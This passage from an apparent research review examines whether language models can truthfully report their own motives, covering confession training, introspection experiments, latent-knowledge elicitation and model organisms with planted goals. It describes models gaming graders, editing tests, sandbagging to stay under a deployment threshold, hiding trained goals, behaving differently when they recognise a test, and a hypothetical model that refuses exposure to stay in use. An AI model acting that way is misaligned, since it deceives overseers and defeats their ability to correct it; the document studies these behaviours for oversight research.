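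In the task with the link, the model was supposed to attract more than 5,000 visitors to a website to fund a gaming program, which sounds like a motive. A model that reports this gives a reason for its behaviour, but it can copy the reason from its instructions. We would still not know why it followed those instructions, or whether it would pursue the same goal without them.

Part of the effect may have come from the model becoming less likely to follow instructions, because it could admit its goal only by ignoring an instruction to keep quiet about it. After the training, the model followed system instructions that conflicted with a user's request 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the admissions but was unlikely to be the main cause. They also note that the results may not apply to goals acquired in training, which a model might pursue without being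 able to describe them.

### Confessions after an answer

OpenAI has trained a more capable model, a version of GPT-5 Thinking, to report its own misconduct without planting any errors. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the experiment. After the model answers a user, a system message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions and objectives that its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the original answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

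In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without getting the counts right, and then confessed that it had not complied.

Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it doesn't mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its violations. If the model misbehaved in 44% of cases, for example, it would have concealed or missed one violation in ten, but if it misbehaved in 11%, it would have concealed or missed four in ten.

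Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why the training might work. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. Once it has cheated, it can confess simply by pointing to the trick. A truthful confession then earns more on average than another lie if it has a better than 50% chance of convincing the grader.

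OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge that often miscounted words. The model learned to give answers that fooled the judge, but its confessions became more accurate until it admitted nearly all of its violations.

The argument is strongest when the misbehavior is easy to identify. A comment on the forum LessWrong, *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, objects that a false claim that an answer is fine is as hard to check as the answer itself. Confession training may then reward whatever the grader finds convincing. The commenter still expects the method to help with blatant cheating, where models can't easily predict which lies would succeed.

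In most of these tests, the conversation contains what the model has to admit. While confessing, the model can reread the instructions and its answer, and it also has access to the internal activity that produced the answer. Barak and colleagues have not yet tested whether that access makes a model better at reporting its own misconduct than another model's. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to genuine confusion, which more candour would not fix. Examples include ambiguous instructions and mistakes that the model hadn't noticed.

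Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, the main change was that it more often said clearly that it had failed an objective, instead of saying it was unsure. The model may have become more honest, but it would show the same improvement if it had only become more thorough.

The exception was a test of sandbagging, in which clear confessions became less common after training. The prompt said that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but the omission is serious for a developer interested in motives, because the threshold was apparently the model's reason for the wrong answers.

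The format may contribute to this, because a confession compares an answer with a list of requirements, and a model can complete the list without explaining any of its choices. In several tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* (2026) trains agents to call a reporting tool when they behave deceptively, which also flags an act without explaining it.

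### When the objective is not in the prompt

Testing whether a model will admit a goal it was trained to have requires a model whose instructions don't state that goal. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) used the Llama version of the reward-model sycophant. It added an adapter that developers switch on only after the model has answered, so that an "honest persona" can review the answer. The adapter's training examples included none of the invented reward-model mistakes that the sycophant exploits.

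The reviewer flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited one of these mistakes and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. Without the adapter, the sycophantic model admitted nothing. An ordinary Llama, which had not been taught about the mistakes, flagged 46.1% of the exploiting answers from visible clues alone. It had not had the review training either, which may explain part of the gap.

Some of the written reviews gave the cause. One explained a detail in an answer with the words "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically". This is closer to a motive than anything the introspection adapter got from the sycophant. But the instruction that starts the review specifies which kind of problem to look for. The sycophant had also been trained on documents describing these mistakes, so the explanation was available to it in words, though not in the prompt. Dietz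 and colleagues overcame its training to keep quiet, which is real progress towards candour. A model that had learned its objective only from rewards, with no text describing it, would be a harder case.

Pressing a model to confess can also produce a false confession. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no planted quirk described specific, sinister-sounding goals about keeping users engaged and collecting data. The details depended largely on how the question was worded. Li and colleagues' low false-alarm rate offers limited reassurance, because their control model could check its prompt and find no secret objective.

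A denial also doesn't show that a model is hiding something. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving surveyed trained model organisms with public weights, including AuditBench, and found none with adequate evidence that the model believed the opposite of what it said. They built 13 new ones and used the models' written reasoning to check their hidden beliefs. Without such a check, a developer whose model gives a denial can't tell whether to train it to be more candid or to find out whether it has anything to report.

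## Why training on outputs may not reach motives

Self-prediction training could help a model that has no usable information about its motives only if practice at describing its outputs also gave it that information. There are four reasons to doubt that it does. The motive may not be active in the network when someone asks about it. The model may learn an easier way to get high scores. Its training as a pleasant assistant may keep it from giving a true but unflattering answer. It may also have no single motive to report. Some of these reasons rest on experiments and others are mostly conjecture, and all face serious objections.

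### Reading a fact or memorising it

Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis for why training their models to predict single answers barely changed the models' reports of their tendencies. When a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about the answer it is about to give, so training only has to connect this information to the report. A model can learn this connection, called a *readout*, quickly and use it on new prompts, because each new prompt produces information about its own answer.

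A tendency may not be available in this way. Suppose our coding agent edits the tests on one project in ten. That rate depends on what its weights would do across many projects, and the agent isn't working on any of them while it reads a question about its habits. According to the hypothesis, no single pass through the network represents the rate, so training can only make the agent memorise a number for the kinds of question it is trained on. Even if the number is correct, it won't help the agent answer other kinds of question.

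This fits the narrow gains that Blandfort and Pawar observed. It would also explain why training on rates had no consistent effect when models were given the exact test questions. A model given the questions already has information about each answer, but has to combine many uncertain answers into one rate, and a memorised number doesn't help with that. However, the researchers call the hypothesis an interpretation. They based it on only nine evaluations, in which the harmful behaviours also tended to take many steps, so they couldn't separate the effects of harm and length.

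They propose four ways to test it:

- Show a model all the questions in a group and ask for its overall rate, then ask about each question separately and average the answers. If the single overall estimate is worse, the model has trouble combining the information.
- Make the model write out its answer before predicting its behaviour. If this helps, the model can simulate itself but doesn't do so unprompted.
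- Test models trained on rates and models trained on single answers on both tasks. The hypothesis predicts almost no transfer in either direction.
- Train a probe to predict a model's rates from its activations while it answers. If the probe succeeds where the model fails, the information is present but unreported.

The probe is the most direct test, and Blandfort and Pawar left it for later work.

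They don't discuss motives, but their reasoning seems to apply to motives too. By the standard used here, "I edited the tests to earn reward" is true if changing the agent's beliefs about reward would change its behaviour. That depends on what would happen in runs that never took place, so the actual run need not contain any record of it. Something in the actual run did cause the edit, and an expectation of reward may have been active then, but it need not be active later, when a developer asks about the edit in a new conversation.

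### How little it takes to get a self-description

The best evidence against this hypothesis is that a small change to a network can produce both a behaviour and a true description of it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, a model that had learned to take risks through a tiny adapter on one layer described itself correctly every time. When models were trained on insecure code, they described themselves correctly in 85% of answers with the tiny adapter and 82% with a much larger one. In a game of making someone say a secret word, the tiny adapter did slightly worse than the larger one (66% against 72% for one word, and 56% against 68% for another). A *steering vector*, a fixed pattern that researchers add to the network's activity, worked about as well.

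In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) suggest why this works. They extracted a single pattern from a fine-tuned adapter and added it to the original model's activity on every prompt. In early layers, this reproduced the adapter's effect on the trained task, although the results varied more and generalised less well. The adapter had apparently learned to add nearly the same pattern whatever the prompt. Shenoy and colleagues also found that adding one fixed pattern to one layer of Qwen3-14B made it report its trained behaviours 2.38 times as often.

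A constant push is active whatever the model is doing, including when it answers questions about itself. So some tendencies seem to have a representation that a model could read, contrary to a strict version of the hypothesis. But the researchers trained these tendencies into finished models, one narrow behaviour at a time, and a constant push is an efficient way to learn such a behaviour. A habit that appears only in certain circumstances, such as an agent editing tests only after honest repairs fail, may take a different form. Kutsyk and Zieliński point out that, in the work by Wang and colleagues, self-awareness weakened when a behaviour depended on a trigger.

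A readable representation of one tendency also may not help a model report another. When researchers added the steering vectors for risk-taking to a model in the insecure-code setting, only 18% to 22% of its answers counted as self-aware. In the other direction, 10% to 11% did. Causal bypassing is also possible here, because a steering vector might simply make the model talk about risk.

### Noticing an injected thought

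The readout idea assumes that a model can learn to report what is active inside it. Lindsey used a method called *concept injection* to test whether Claude models could already do this. To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activity when it was asked to talk about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the pattern to the model's activity while it responded.

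A trial counted as a success if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it noticed something, and only then named the concept. If it had mentioned the concept first, it could have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported an injected thought. Injection also didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which is evidence against a general bias towards agreement.

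In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" and the model replied that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The concept affected what the model wrote, but the model didn't report it. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, just two of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the injection. A model may therefore need a description of the kind of thing to look for, which a developer asking about an unknown motive can't supply.

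Noticing an injection is also different from identifying it. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* points out that an injection of "bread" might make a model say "bread" directly, so whether the model says it noticed anything is the more informative part of its answer. (A later edit to that post says even this may not be conclusive.) Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), separated the two abilities in open models. As Singh and colleagues summarise their argument, models can tell that something is wrong but can't reliably name the concept, and often guess common words. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that separate components affect whether a model reports an injection and which position in the text it names. Reporting a motive requires the harder ability, identification, because it is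 little use for an agent to know that something is influencing it without knowing what.

Another of Lindsey's experiments came closer to motives. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply as if Claude had written it. When asked about the word, Claude normally said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into Claude's activity before that reply, Claude tended to say it had meant to write the word. Claude evidently used its earlier activity to judge whether the word was intended. This is some evidence that a model can report an intention, in the limited sense of what it was about to say, but it doesn't show that the model can report why.

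### Training a model to notice more

Several groups have since trained models to detect injections. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models on 500 injected concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 7.9% of injections before training and 95.5% afterwards. After training, it also named the concept in 71.2% of trials and gave no false alarms.

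The models could therefore generalise to new concepts, but they did poorly on patterns that the researchers had computed differently. In tests on Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was at least 64% for patterns pointing in roughly the same direction as the training patterns, and at most 9% for the others. The training also included random patterns as examples of what not to report, which may have helped make detection this narrow. Singh and colleagues say that fine-tuning in such studies may install a mechanism for one task rather than reveal a general ability.

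Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections raised Llama 3.1 8B's probability of answering "yes" as much for "Can humans breathe underwater?" as for a question about injected thoughts. Because this made yes-or-no questions a poor test for small models, they instead asked models which of ten sentences had received the injection. Training raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%.

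Hahami and colleagues then tested whether the skill transferred to a question the model had not been trained on, which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The best average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, though they describe this as generalisation. At the best combination of layer and injection strength, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, which suggests that the skill carried over in some conditions, but not reliably.

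Other researchers have trained models to report states that occur naturally. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) used models that send each word through a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. One question was which expert a given layer had ranked highest for the word "cat". In one of the models, a random guess would be right one time in 256. Geiping found that models could learn to answer several kinds of question about their own workings without losing other abilities.

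Geiping compares a model's ability to predict its own outputs to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. An arm has a position whether or not anyone reports it, and an observer can check that position. Geiping argues that most of the training questions in Perez and Long's proposal have answers that can be checked in the same way, but that their questions about desires belong to introspection, where there may be no independent fact to compare with the report. This difference is a reason to expect less transfer from the first kind of question to the second, though a skill can carry over between different kinds of question.

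Even a state that is certainly active may be hard to report. In one version of their neuron experiments, Tang and colleagues switched the trained adapter off while the model read the text, so the neurons worked as they had before training. The reports were still accurate on ordinary text, but they were no better than chance when the researchers overwrote a neuron's value. The models apparently couldn't access the value itself until training changed how the network processed the text. A simple readout could therefore fail to detect a motive even if the motive is active when someone asks about it.

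*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) makes a comparison much like the one Blandfort and Pawar want for rates. It tests whether a probe can identify which sentence received an injection, and whether the model itself can, at different stages of the model's training. No one has yet made such a comparison for a motive.

### Cheaper ways to be right

Training strengthens whatever produces the correct label, and a model can often produce it with little self-knowledge. When someone asks "What would your first word be if you were asked X?", it can just start answering X. Naphade and colleagues saw signs of this in Qwen3-8B. They trained it to begin its answers to 500 ordinary questions with randomly assigned words, then asked it a question that was not in the training data, "What will my first word likely be?" The model had learned to give the assigned words in response to this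 question too, as if the answer to a prompt were also the answer to a question about that prompt.

This shortcut works for surface properties, where it may be the same thing as self-simulation, but it works badly for motives. "Why did you edit the tests?" contains something like the question "Why would an agent edit tests?", which a model can answer with a plausible explanation unrelated to its own behaviour.

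A model can also explain its behavior by describing AI assistants in general, using a shared picture that Blandfort and Pawar suspect models learn from text. If most assistants edit tests because they want the tests to pass, a model can learn to give this explanation and usually be right. The explanation would be wrong in the unusual cases, which developers most need to find.

Geiping adds that the usual training procedure may encourage such shortcuts. Once training has changed the model's behaviour, the model can match an outdated label only by reconstructing it from the text of the question, not by reading its own current state. Geiping therefore recommends generating fresh labels as training proceeds. But Guo and colleagues' results showed that outdated labels don't always have this effect.

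Better training data could make the shortcuts less useful. Blandfort and Pawar designed their labels for deviations from a typical model to do this. After training on these labels, the correlation between Llama's predictions and its own behaviour rose from 0.47 to 0.84 on groups of questions left out of training, and DeepSeek's rose from −0.12 to 0.58. They measured that behaviour after the training, so the models weren't just describing how they had behaved before it. However, the test questions were of the same general kind as the training questions.

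Tang and colleagues' training on overwritten neuron values blocked the shortcut more fully, because the model could no longer work out the answer from the text alone. To do this for motives, researchers would need many models that behave alike for different reasons, each labelled with its reason. Adding other kinds of variety might not be enough, since Shenoy and colleagues' adapters soon stopped improving on unfamiliar behaviours.

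### Reassuring answers

Developers also train chatbots to have a consistent and agreeable character, which Kutsyk and Zieliński expect to interfere with self-reports. Such a model tends to describe itself as helpful and harmless when asked, and they see no reason why one recently learned behaviour should override such a heavily reinforced response. When they trained their own adapters with a random pattern of similar geometry instead of the pattern for the learned behaviour, the models didn't report the behaviour.

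This shows that the right pattern has to be active, but not that character training normally keeps it inactive. The flattering bias in Blandfort and Pawar's results is more direct evidence that models favour reassuring answers. On PropensityBench, where the behaviour is plainly harmful, most of the models kept denying it even after fine-tuning.

One can reply that this is only a barrier to expression, which further training could lower. Experiments on injected concepts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* support this reply. Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections at a low strength. When the researchers removed the pattern of activity associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, but false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of injections it both detected and correctly named rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. In a separate experiment, training one fixed pattern into the model raised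 detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) found a similar barrier in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied that anyone had injected a concept, but its internal activity contained clear signs that it had detected the injection, which faded in the final layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

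Training can create a model's ability to detect injections, as well as hide an ability it already has. Before any chat training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo, another open model, the ability to tell the difference first appeared after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone didn't produce it. Ordinary self-prediction training also uses only correct answers, so when researchers train a model to report on itself, the training method may matter as well as the data.

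The reply is also weaker for tendencies than for injected concepts. Blandfort and Pawar found no sign of hidden knowledge, although some models' answers about sycophancy were systematically the reverse of the truth, so they did contain some information in distorted form. Researchers also know the right answer on every trial with injections, but not with motives. Lowering a model's resistance to admitting bad motives might produce more true admissions, more invented ones, or both.

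### When there is no single motive

All of this assumes that there is a motive to find. According to Blandfort and Pawar, any test of self-prediction makes a similar assumption, that the report and the behaviour come from a common disposition. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions* raises a related doubt about self-reports. Because the patterns for different behaviours had little in common, it suggests that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" in different contexts instead of having one unified self-awareness.

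A coding agent might edit tests out of a habit that appears only after several failed repairs, with no aim beyond the next step. Or it might have conflicting drives. Suppose that passing the tests has a weight of 2 in its decision and obeying the instruction to leave them alone has a weight of −1.5. Using the logistic formula from earlier, the probability that it edits the tests is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2-1.5)}} \approx 62\%.$$

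If stricter wording changes the instruction's weight to −4, the probability falls to about 12%, even though the drive to pass the tests is just as strong. "I wanted the tests to pass" would be true in both cases, but it leaves out the drive that explains the difference.

An accurate report would have to name both drives and specify when each one determines the behaviour. For example, an agent might report, "If honest repairs fail and I can't flag the problem, I usually edit the tests, but I usually don't if the instructions strictly forbid it." If the behaviour were only a habit, the report should identify it as one and describe what triggers it. Such reports would be longer and less satisfying than a single motive, but a developer could use them to predict what the agent will do. They would also require different training, because labels that always name one motive would teach a model to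 pick one when it has several and invent one when it has none.

At least one model, the reward-model sycophant, does seem to pursue a unified goal, but researchers built it deliberately, and it isn't clear how often ordinary training produces such a goal. People also have mixed motives and can still say useful things about them, so a lack of unity makes the task harder but not impossible.

### Which parts rest on experiment

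The argument about shortcuts has the strongest experimental support, from Blandfort and Pawar's comparisons between models and from Tang and colleagues' work on neurons. There is also good evidence that models give reassuring answers about themselves. Researchers have shown that they can lower a barrier to expression, but mostly in experiments with injected concepts, and applying those results to motives is conjecture.

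Blandfort and Pawar's hypothesis fits their results, but nobody has run the probe that would test it most directly, and the steering-vector results are evidence against a strict version of it. It is also conjecture that a motive is inactive when someone asks about it. Researchers have measured large changes in behaviour between contexts, but these could come from separate habits, conflicting drives, or one goal pursued in different ways. Models may well differ in whether they have a single motive to report.

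## Why a report about a motive is hard to check

Researchers can check a model's prediction that the second character of its answer will be "u" by running the model, but they have no comparable check for its report that it edited the tests to earn a high score. They have to infer the motive from what the model does, and different motives can produce the same actions. Self-prediction training takes its labels from actual behaviour, so it has no labels for questions about motives.

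### Two motives and one record

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a coding agent that earns reward by passing tests and pleasing a reward model. At least three kinds of motive would lead this agent to earn the maximum reward. It could want the reward itself. It could have some long-term aim, and seek reward only because high-scoring models survive training and get deployed. Or it could have several narrow aims, such as passing tests and flattering users, that together happen to earn the maximum reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, points out that an agent with any of these motives would cheat whenever cheating earns more reward.

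Suppose our coding agent is one of two models. Model A's goal is a high score. Model B's goal is to stay in use, and it has learned that developers keep the models that score well.

| Situation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| An honest repair works | Repairs the program | Repairs the program |
| Honest repairs fail, and the grader looks only at test results | Edits the tests | Edits the tests |
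| Honest repairs fail, and the grader penalises edited tests | Reports the problem | Reports the problem |
| Developers credibly offer a high score for sabotaging the program | Accepts | Refuses |

The post calls an offer like the one in the last row an "honest test". Model A takes the reward, even though it expects the developers to train this tendency away before release. Model B refuses because accepting would expose it.

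If the training includes only situations like the first three, the two models have identical records, so every question about their outputs has the same label for both. The records don't show why either model edited the tests. Researchers could label the question "Why did you edit the tests?" with the answer "I wanted a high score", and both models would learn to say it, but it would be true only of Model A. More tests of the same kinds would not reveal the error.

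Bayes' rule gives the same result. If $D$ is the record of a model's actions, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

Both models would produce the record with the same probability, so the middle fraction is 1. The record therefore doesn't change the developer's opinion about which model they have, however many tasks it covers.

This argument applies fully only to models that always do what best serves their motive. Real models make mistakes, and A's mistakes might differ from B's. More varied training can also expose a model that has only a patchwork of narrow aims, because it does badly on a new kind of task where none of them applies. But variety alone doesn't distinguish A from B, since both have general motives that apply to every task.

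The agent's beliefs are uncertain too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that we can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We can infer what an animal believes from what it does because we have a good idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, we often know only the actions, so the coding agent may have made its edit because it misread the task or because it wanted a high score.

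Some questions about beliefs and motives may also be too fine-grained to have an answer. In an example from Smith and colleagues, someone believes they left their keycard at home, but there may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Similarly, "I wanted a high score" and "I wanted the grader's approval" might predict the same behaviour in every situation that matters, in which case it would make little sense to ask which is true.

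### Learning to give the checker's answer

A model trained to answer checkable questions truthfully might not answer uncheckable ones truthfully. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. Part of the system predicts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. If a thief is going to make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there, the predictor must infer this to predict the picture accurately. To get at this knowledge, the developers train a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

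People can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for them to know what happened. Two different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's internal information about the diamond into words. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers differ only when someone deceives the camera so well that no person could tell. The translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. Training includes no such cases, so it gives no reason to prefer the translator. If the people labelling the data sometimes make mistakes, the simulator has a lower training loss than the translator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

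The main reply is that translation should be easier to learn than simulation. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the translator only has to retrieve that information, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. Developers could strengthen this advantage by penalising reporters that are complicated or slow.

Christiano and colleagues take this reply seriously but find possible exceptions. If the predictor represents the world very differently from people, for instance as a vast number of atoms, translating "diamond" into its terms could take more work than imitating a person. They are more hopeful about penalising slow reporters, because a translator can reuse the predictor's work, but they leave open whether a well-chosen set of questions would favour the translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss another proposal, which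 is to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict. However, a simulator could earn this reward by choosing at random among the possibilities that fit the video.

These exceptions show only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues reject any method for which they can describe one plausible failure, because they want methods that would work on systems far more capable than today's. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved a formal version of the problem. They assume that the checker is always right during training but makes mistakes in some situations outside it. If the training method doesn't favor any agent over others that do equally well, it may then produce an agent that gives the answers the checker would accept instead of an honest agent. The theorem doesn't estimate how large this risk is, and it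 leaves open the possibility that a method that does favor some of these agents, perhaps based on what happens inside the network, could avoid the problem.

Both papers discuss facts about the outside world, and Christiano and colleagues explicitly set aside claims about what an AI system is "trying" to do. The problem is probably worse for motives, because nobody can inspect a motive the way someone can eventually open the vault and look for the diamond. In self-prediction training, the labels are right because they come from running the model. If a developer asks after training why the agent edited the tests, a direct translator would give the agent's actual reason. A simulator would give the reason that a developer reading the record would find most likely, and it could have answered every training question correctly without ever looking for the actual reason.

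Models can sometimes learn to report what they believe. Li and colleagues' experiments on candour suggest that this requires training labels that agree with the model's beliefs, but no one knows which labels about its motives would do so.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes varying the quality of oversight during training, telling the model how good the oversight is each time, and then asking it in use to answer as if the evaluator were ideal. This could work for questions where better oversight gives better labels, because the model could learn what changes as oversight improves. But when the question is about motives, a more careful evaluator who sees only the same record still can't distinguish Model A from Model B.

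### Models with planted goals

Researchers can partly make up for not knowing a model's real motives by building model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular goal, and comparing each model's report with the goal they gave it. They can also build one model with the goal and another without it, which they can't do with a goal that arose by accident.

As with the introspection adapters, though, the label records only what the researchers meant to teach. Fine-tuning rewards actions, and a model may learn the actions without the goal. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out. The dog may want its owner to believe it needs to, or it may have learned that whining leads to playing in the garden. One could test this by seeing whether the dog stops whining when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a model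 that misbehaves only after a certain phrase could be following a plan or reacting to the phrase.

Training a model on invented documents sometimes changes what it believes, as intended. According to Smith and colleagues, this works less reliably when the belief is implausible, and researchers have to check the result with the same methods they use on any other model. Training the model to hide the belief makes checking even harder, because the model no longer reveals the belief when asked. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect more than what a model says about them. For example, researchers have trained models to believe that the user is a man or a woman and to hide this belief, which still affects the advice the models give.

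Wrong labels can also reward false reports. Suppose researchers try to give 100 models a goal and label them all as having it, but 20 learn only a set of habits. A reporting method that is always truthful reports no goal in those 20 cases and scores 80%. A method that reports whatever the researchers intended scores 100%. In a related result, Friedl and colleagues prove that if a checker's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that does as well as possible will reproduce the checker's answers, including the mistakes.

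A model might also be playing a role. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from an honesty test in which it was a secret agent hiding a security breach from the president. It answered with what read like a scene from a novel, including descriptions of its posture and voice. The test would count the answer as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction without trying to deceive anyone. Similarly, if a model organism treats its planted goal as part of a role, the label describes the character's goal rather than the model's own.

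### Situations that separate motives

The honest test in the table needs no planted goal. It puts a model in a situation where its possible motives would lead to different choices, as Højmark and colleagues did by changing what a model believed about its grader. This test comes closest to this report's counterfactual standard for motives. It also relies on the model's actions, which the model can't make match its account just by choosing better words.

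A refusal is still hard to interpret. Model B refuses the offer because it wants to stay in use, but a model that objects to sabotage would refuse it too. To tell these motives apart, researchers would need another situation, such as one where refusing to do harm would get the model withdrawn from use.

The rarer and stranger a situation is, the more it looks like a test. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from the honesty test and asked what job the sender most likely had. It often answered AI safety researcher or AI engineer, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that it may also behave worse, because nothing real is at stake.

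This has already affected safety assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested. Blandfort and Pawar could not rule out the same problem in their study, where some frontier models almost never misbehaved on the longer tasks. Those models may be well behaved, or they may have recognised the tests.

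However, recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect in each case. They could offer a model the same choice in several versions, some of which look more like ordinary work than others, and see whether its decision changes.

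Changing a model's beliefs through its prompt has a similar weakness. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it usually kept to this identity even when pressed. When they used prompts from the honesty test instead, it dropped its assigned identity almost every time they told it to stop playing a role. If a prompt tells the coding agent that nobody will score its work, the agent may believe this or merely play along. Its choice shows what it does when it expects no reward only if it believes the prompt.

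### Looking inside the network

Researchers could instead look for a pattern of internal activity that represents the motive. They might find one that is active when the agent expects a score, remove it, and see whether the agent stops editing the tests. This method doesn't depend on what the model says about itself, and it may work even when the model recognises that it is being tested. In an experiment cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

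But researchers first have to show that the pattern represents wanting a score. Removing it might stop the agent from editing the tests because the agent no longer understands what the tests are for. Researchers usually find and validate such a pattern by comparing runs in which the motive is present with runs in which it is absent, which again requires labelled examples. Smith and colleagues make this point about detecting deception, and they consider the shortage of reliable examples the main obstacle.

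A motive may also not correspond to any single pattern inside the network. A chess program can often attack by moving one piece out of another's way without having an internal feature for that tactic, because its search for good moves finds each such move separately. Smith and colleagues think this exact mechanism is unlikely in language models, but a motive could similarly be a regularity in behaviour with no single internal cause. "It wants a high score" would then usefully describe the agent, but a search for the corresponding pattern would fail.

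A model's written reasoning can also supply labels when the model states its intention. Smith and colleagues regard these labels as generally sound for the models of 2025, which needed to reason in writing to carry out complicated deception. But a method that relies on these labels counts a motive as absent whenever the model doesn't write it down. Researchers who tested motive reports only on cases with a written motive would learn little about models that don't write their motives down.

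### What one admission is worth

Even a signal that works on model organisms may be of little help in judging a model of unknown character. Shenoy and colleagues tested an introspection adapter on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag, meaning to underperform on purpose. Ten other detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter, the two models claimed some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for models that misbehaved in other ways.

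Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model sandbags, and one response claims that it does. If these rates apply, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.330}{0.05 \times 0.330 + 0.95 \times 0.158} \approx 0.10.$$

The claim doubles the developer's estimate of the probability of sandbagging, but nine out of ten such claims would still be false. A response without such a claim lowers the probability only to about 4%. For a single claim to make sandbagging as likely as not, the rate of false claims would have to be about 1.7% instead of 15.8%.

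Asking the same model again may not help much, because these rates are per response, and responses from the same model with the same adapter are not independent. If they were, five claims in a row would raise the probability to about 68%. If instead the adapter always reported sandbagging for some models and never for others, five claims from one model would be no more evidence than one, and the probability would stay at 10%. The real figure is probably somewhere in between. To find it, researchers would need to measure how often each of many models makes the claim, instead of pooling all the responses.

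The two rates are also uncertain. The higher one comes from only two models. Shenoy and colleagues counted any claim of deliberate underperformance, and most of them gave the wrong details, such as a password like the ones in the adapter's training data. They also note that the two models might share some feature unrelated to sandbagging, such as a style of response, with the sandbagging models from the adapter's training.

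They had no harmless models for comparison, so an ordinary model's false-claim rate may differ from 15.8%. False reports of other kinds can be far more common. In the cases where Kutsyk and Zieliński found that the adapter almost never gave a true report, more than 95% of its responses described a behaviour that the model didn't have. A developer therefore can't take a confident report from the adapter as a sign that the model has the behaviour described.

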